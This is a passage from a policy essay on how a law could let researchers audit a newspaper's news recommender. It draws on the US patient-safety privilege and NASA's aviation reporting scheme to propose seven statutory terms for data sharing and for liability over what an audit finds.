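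In the US today, the platform could refuse the request, sue over the test accounts and close them. PATA would require it to supply the data and protect it from claims over the release. The Senate's 2023 text would also have the FTC require platforms to keep users informed about what data platforms must share and how the law protects users' privacy. The immunity for collecting data without the platform's help may have narrowed since then. The 2023 text barred every civil claim over such collection, whereas PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, describes the 2025 version as protecting researchers and journalists from lawsuits by platforms.

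### Two ways in which sharing can cost the newspaper

Suppose the team unexpectedly finds in the log that the newspaper's system infers subscribers' politics without a valid legal basis and shows housing advertisements to some ethnic groups but not others. Subscribers could sue over the profiling, and people who weren't shown the advertisements might have a discrimination claim. These are claims about findings, since the newspaper was already liable before the team asked for anything.

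A company lawyer will still count these claims as a cost of sharing. If the claims would cost €2 million and there is a 5% chance of anyone discovering the problem without an audit, the expected cost is €100,000. If an audit raises that chance to 60%, the expected cost rises to €1.2 million. Agreeing to the audit therefore makes the newspaper €1.1 million worse off on average, even though its legal liability hasn't changed.

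A statute could let the newspaper open its data without adding liability for the sharing itself, either by barring claims that arise from the sharing or by making it lawful. It could remove the other €1.1 million only by shielding the newspaper from the consequences of what the team finds. US law offers two precedents for such a shield.

### The privilege for patient-safety reports

In 2005 Congress created a privilege to encourage hospitals to report and study their mistakes. A hospital can send its analysis of a harmful event to a patient safety organisation, which looks for lessons and often works with many hospitals. The U.S. Code generally prevents anyone from obtaining that analysis by subpoena or using it as evidence in a civil case. A criminal court can use it only after a judge has examined it in private and found that it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case and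 is not reasonably available elsewhere. The analysis must also stay confidential, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material can face a penalty of up to $10,000 for each disclosure.

The privilege doesn't cover medical records, bills and other original records, and a hospital can't change that by sending a copy to the organisation. An injured patient can therefore still sue and get her records, but she usually can't get the hospital's own explanation of what went wrong.

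If the same rules applied to the newspaper, its log would be an original record and the team's analysis would be privileged. A subscriber could demand the log in court, but she would have to pay someone to analyse it again. The team's publication plan would also fail, because the team would have to disguise the newspaper unless it agreed to be named. Academics might still learn something from a paper about "a regional newspaper", but the newspaper's subscribers would not know that it concerned them.

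The privilege has had mixed results. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), concluded that after 20 years the programme's promise "remains unfulfilled". Among hospital patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, 27% suffered harm during their care in 2008 and 25% in 2018. The programme might have prevented a worse result, but the inspector general found little research on its national effect.

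Hospitals have also been reluctant to rely on the privilege. Some avoid the programme because they doubt the protection would hold up in court, and state courts have disagreed about how to interpret it. Others take part but report less than they could, or don't want their data to go to the national database. That database received 200,110 reports in 2022, while a single patient safety organisation told the inspector general that it collects 500,000 a year. Many organisations also hold back because their data formats are incompatible and they see little benefit in contributing.

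The programme looks better at the level of individual hospitals. In 2019 HHS OIG reported that 80% of the hospitals working with a patient safety organisation thought its feedback had helped prevent further harm. This is the hospitals' own opinion, but it suggests that confidential analysis can help the people who receive it. An audit, however, is also meant to inform outsiders.

### The limited immunity for aviation reports

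The aviation scheme began after a TWA crew misunderstood an air traffic instruction in December 1974 and flew into a mountaintop on the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

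Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report hazards and mistakes to NASA, the US space agency, which has no power to punish them. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes the names and returns a dated slip to the person who reported, as proof of the report. The FAA, which regulates US aviation, will not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident.

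The FAA can still act if it learns of a violation from another source. It may make a formal finding against the pilot, but it won't impose a fine or suspend her licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found her in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years
- she reported it within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

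Since 1976, NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports through the scheme and issued more than 8,150 alerts. It says the reports contributed to collision-avoidance technology and to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions for pilots at critical stages of a flight. NASA runs the scheme and was writing for its anniversary, but it accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

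The scheme does not shield airlines from the families of people killed in a crash. A court considered that kind of protection in 2008, after families suing over a Comair crash that killed 49 people in Kentucky sought reports that employees had filed under a related programme, which airlines run with the FAA. Comair argued that the programme would "wither and die" without a privilege. Claims Journal (2008) reported that Southwest Airlines, a pilots' union and the FAA also warned of harm to confidential reporting. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) reports that the judge let the families have the reports under a confidentiality order and told Comair to take its policy arguments to Congress or the FAA. Airlines still run these programmes, so Comair's prediction was too pessimistic.

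Good reporting also does not guarantee that anyone will act. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The federal accident investigators' summary, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (NTSB, 2026), found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport but did not act in time to correct the problem. The summary does not state whether any of the data came from protected reports. The case is still a reason to be wary of an arrangement in which injured people give up their claims in exchange for an organisation's promise to learn from its mistakes.

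### Whether to shield the newspaper from the findings

Supporters of a shield can argue that it does not harm subscribers. A newspaper that fears the findings will refuse the audit, and nobody will learn about the profiling. With a shield, the newspaper might agree to the audit and at least correct its system. Future subscribers would benefit, and past ones would be no worse off than if the audit had never happened.

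That argument assumes that the problem would otherwise have stayed secret. A whistleblower or a regulator might have found it, and a broad shield could then keep people from using the evidence. The newspapers with the most to hide would gain the most from commissioning an audit. Similarly, experts at one patient advocacy group told HHS OIG that hospitals may be using the privilege to avoid accountability, for example by reporting an event solely to keep it from the patient and her family. The inspector general did not establish whether this happens.

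A shield would probably do more harm in news than in medicine. An injured patient often knows that something went wrong, but a subscriber sees only her own front page, so she can't tell that other people received more political news or that the newspaper guessed how she votes. The audit may be her only chance of finding out. If the research paper were public but inadmissible as evidence, she could read that the newspaper had broken the law in her case but couldn't use that finding in court.

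Some publishers will cooperate without legal protection, as *Ekstra Bladet* did. Findings should therefore stay actionable, even though some newspapers will then refuse to take part.

The aviation scheme's waiver of fines for inadvertent, self-reported breaches is worth copying. A regulator could waive its fine if the newspaper reported the breach within 30 days of learning about it from the audit, stopped the practice and had no similar breach in the past five years. Subscribers could still bring claims against the newspaper. Under the GDPR, regulators must already consider intent and self-reporting when they set fines, so in the EU the waiver would mainly make the result more predictable.

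### Minimum terms for a law that protects both sides

The case suggests seven terms for a statute. The statute would let newspapers refuse to hand over editorial records, because forcing them to do so raises serious problems of press freedom.

1. **Eligibility.** The law should cover any news recommender, whatever its size, so that it includes newspapers and aggregators. Only researchers at independent non-profit institutions should receive logs, but journalists should also be able to collect public pages themselves. An independent body should approve each request for a log, so that the newspaper can't reserve its data for friendly academics. The U.S. Senate's 2023 bill would forbid rejecting an application because of the researcher's nationality or political affiliation, and this law should do the same.

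2. **Purpose.** Researchers should use the data only to study what the recommender shows, to whom and with what effect. They should not identify subscribers, sell the data or pass them to the police. The 2023 bill excludes researchers affiliated with law enforcement or intelligence agencies, which is a sensible precaution with a list of people's political reading.

3. **Security.** The approving body should set safeguards to match the sensitivity of the log, and the university should carry insurance against a leak. A neutral host could hold the data, much as NASA stands between pilots and the FAA. Bernstein and colleagues proposed a joint laboratory for research on news recommenders, which could take on this job. Subscribers should receive notice before the newspaper shares anything.

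4. **Free publication.** The newspaper should have three weeks to identify personal data or trade secrets, and an independent person should settle disputes quickly. Neither the newspaper nor a government agency should have a veto. The team should be able to keep a secure copy of the data so that others can check its results.

5. **Protection from contract claims.** The operator should not be able to sue over the collection of public pages for an audit, or close the accounts involved, merely because its terms forbid the method. The U.S. Senate amendment drafted by Coons has useful wording here, because it applies "notwithstanding that such collection may violate the terms of service". A new law should also treat paid pages as public, as the amendment does, and extend the protection to the operator's own circumvention claims, on condition that the team does not overload the site.

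6. **Protection for compliant sharing.** Neither the newspaper nor the university should be liable merely because one sent the log and the other received it. Unlike PATA's immunity, this one should cover the university and depend only on whether each side followed the conditions for the project.

7. **What stays actionable.** People should be able to sue over careless security, data sent beyond what the approving body allowed, and misuse by researchers. They should also keep every claim they would have had without the audit, and courts should be able to admit the published paper under the ordinary rules of evidence. Someone who needs the log for a lawsuit should ask the newspaper for it first. Patient safety organisations have similar protection under the U.S. Code, which generally spares them from producing information that is reasonably available elsewhere.

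The sixth term would work differently in the US and the EU. Congress could bar federal and state claims over the release. An EU member state can't take away the right to compensation under the GDPR, but it can make more of the sharing lawful by creating a clear research exemption for data that reveal political opinions. A subscriber could still sue, but would lose if the newspaper and the university had met the conditions. News agencies' copyright would need a separate solution, such as sharing links instead of text.

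Under such a law, a subscriber could not win a lawsuit just because the university had her reading history. She could still sue the university if it carelessly leaked that history. If the research paper revealed that the newspaper had unlawfully guessed her politics, she could sue the newspaper and use the research paper as evidence.
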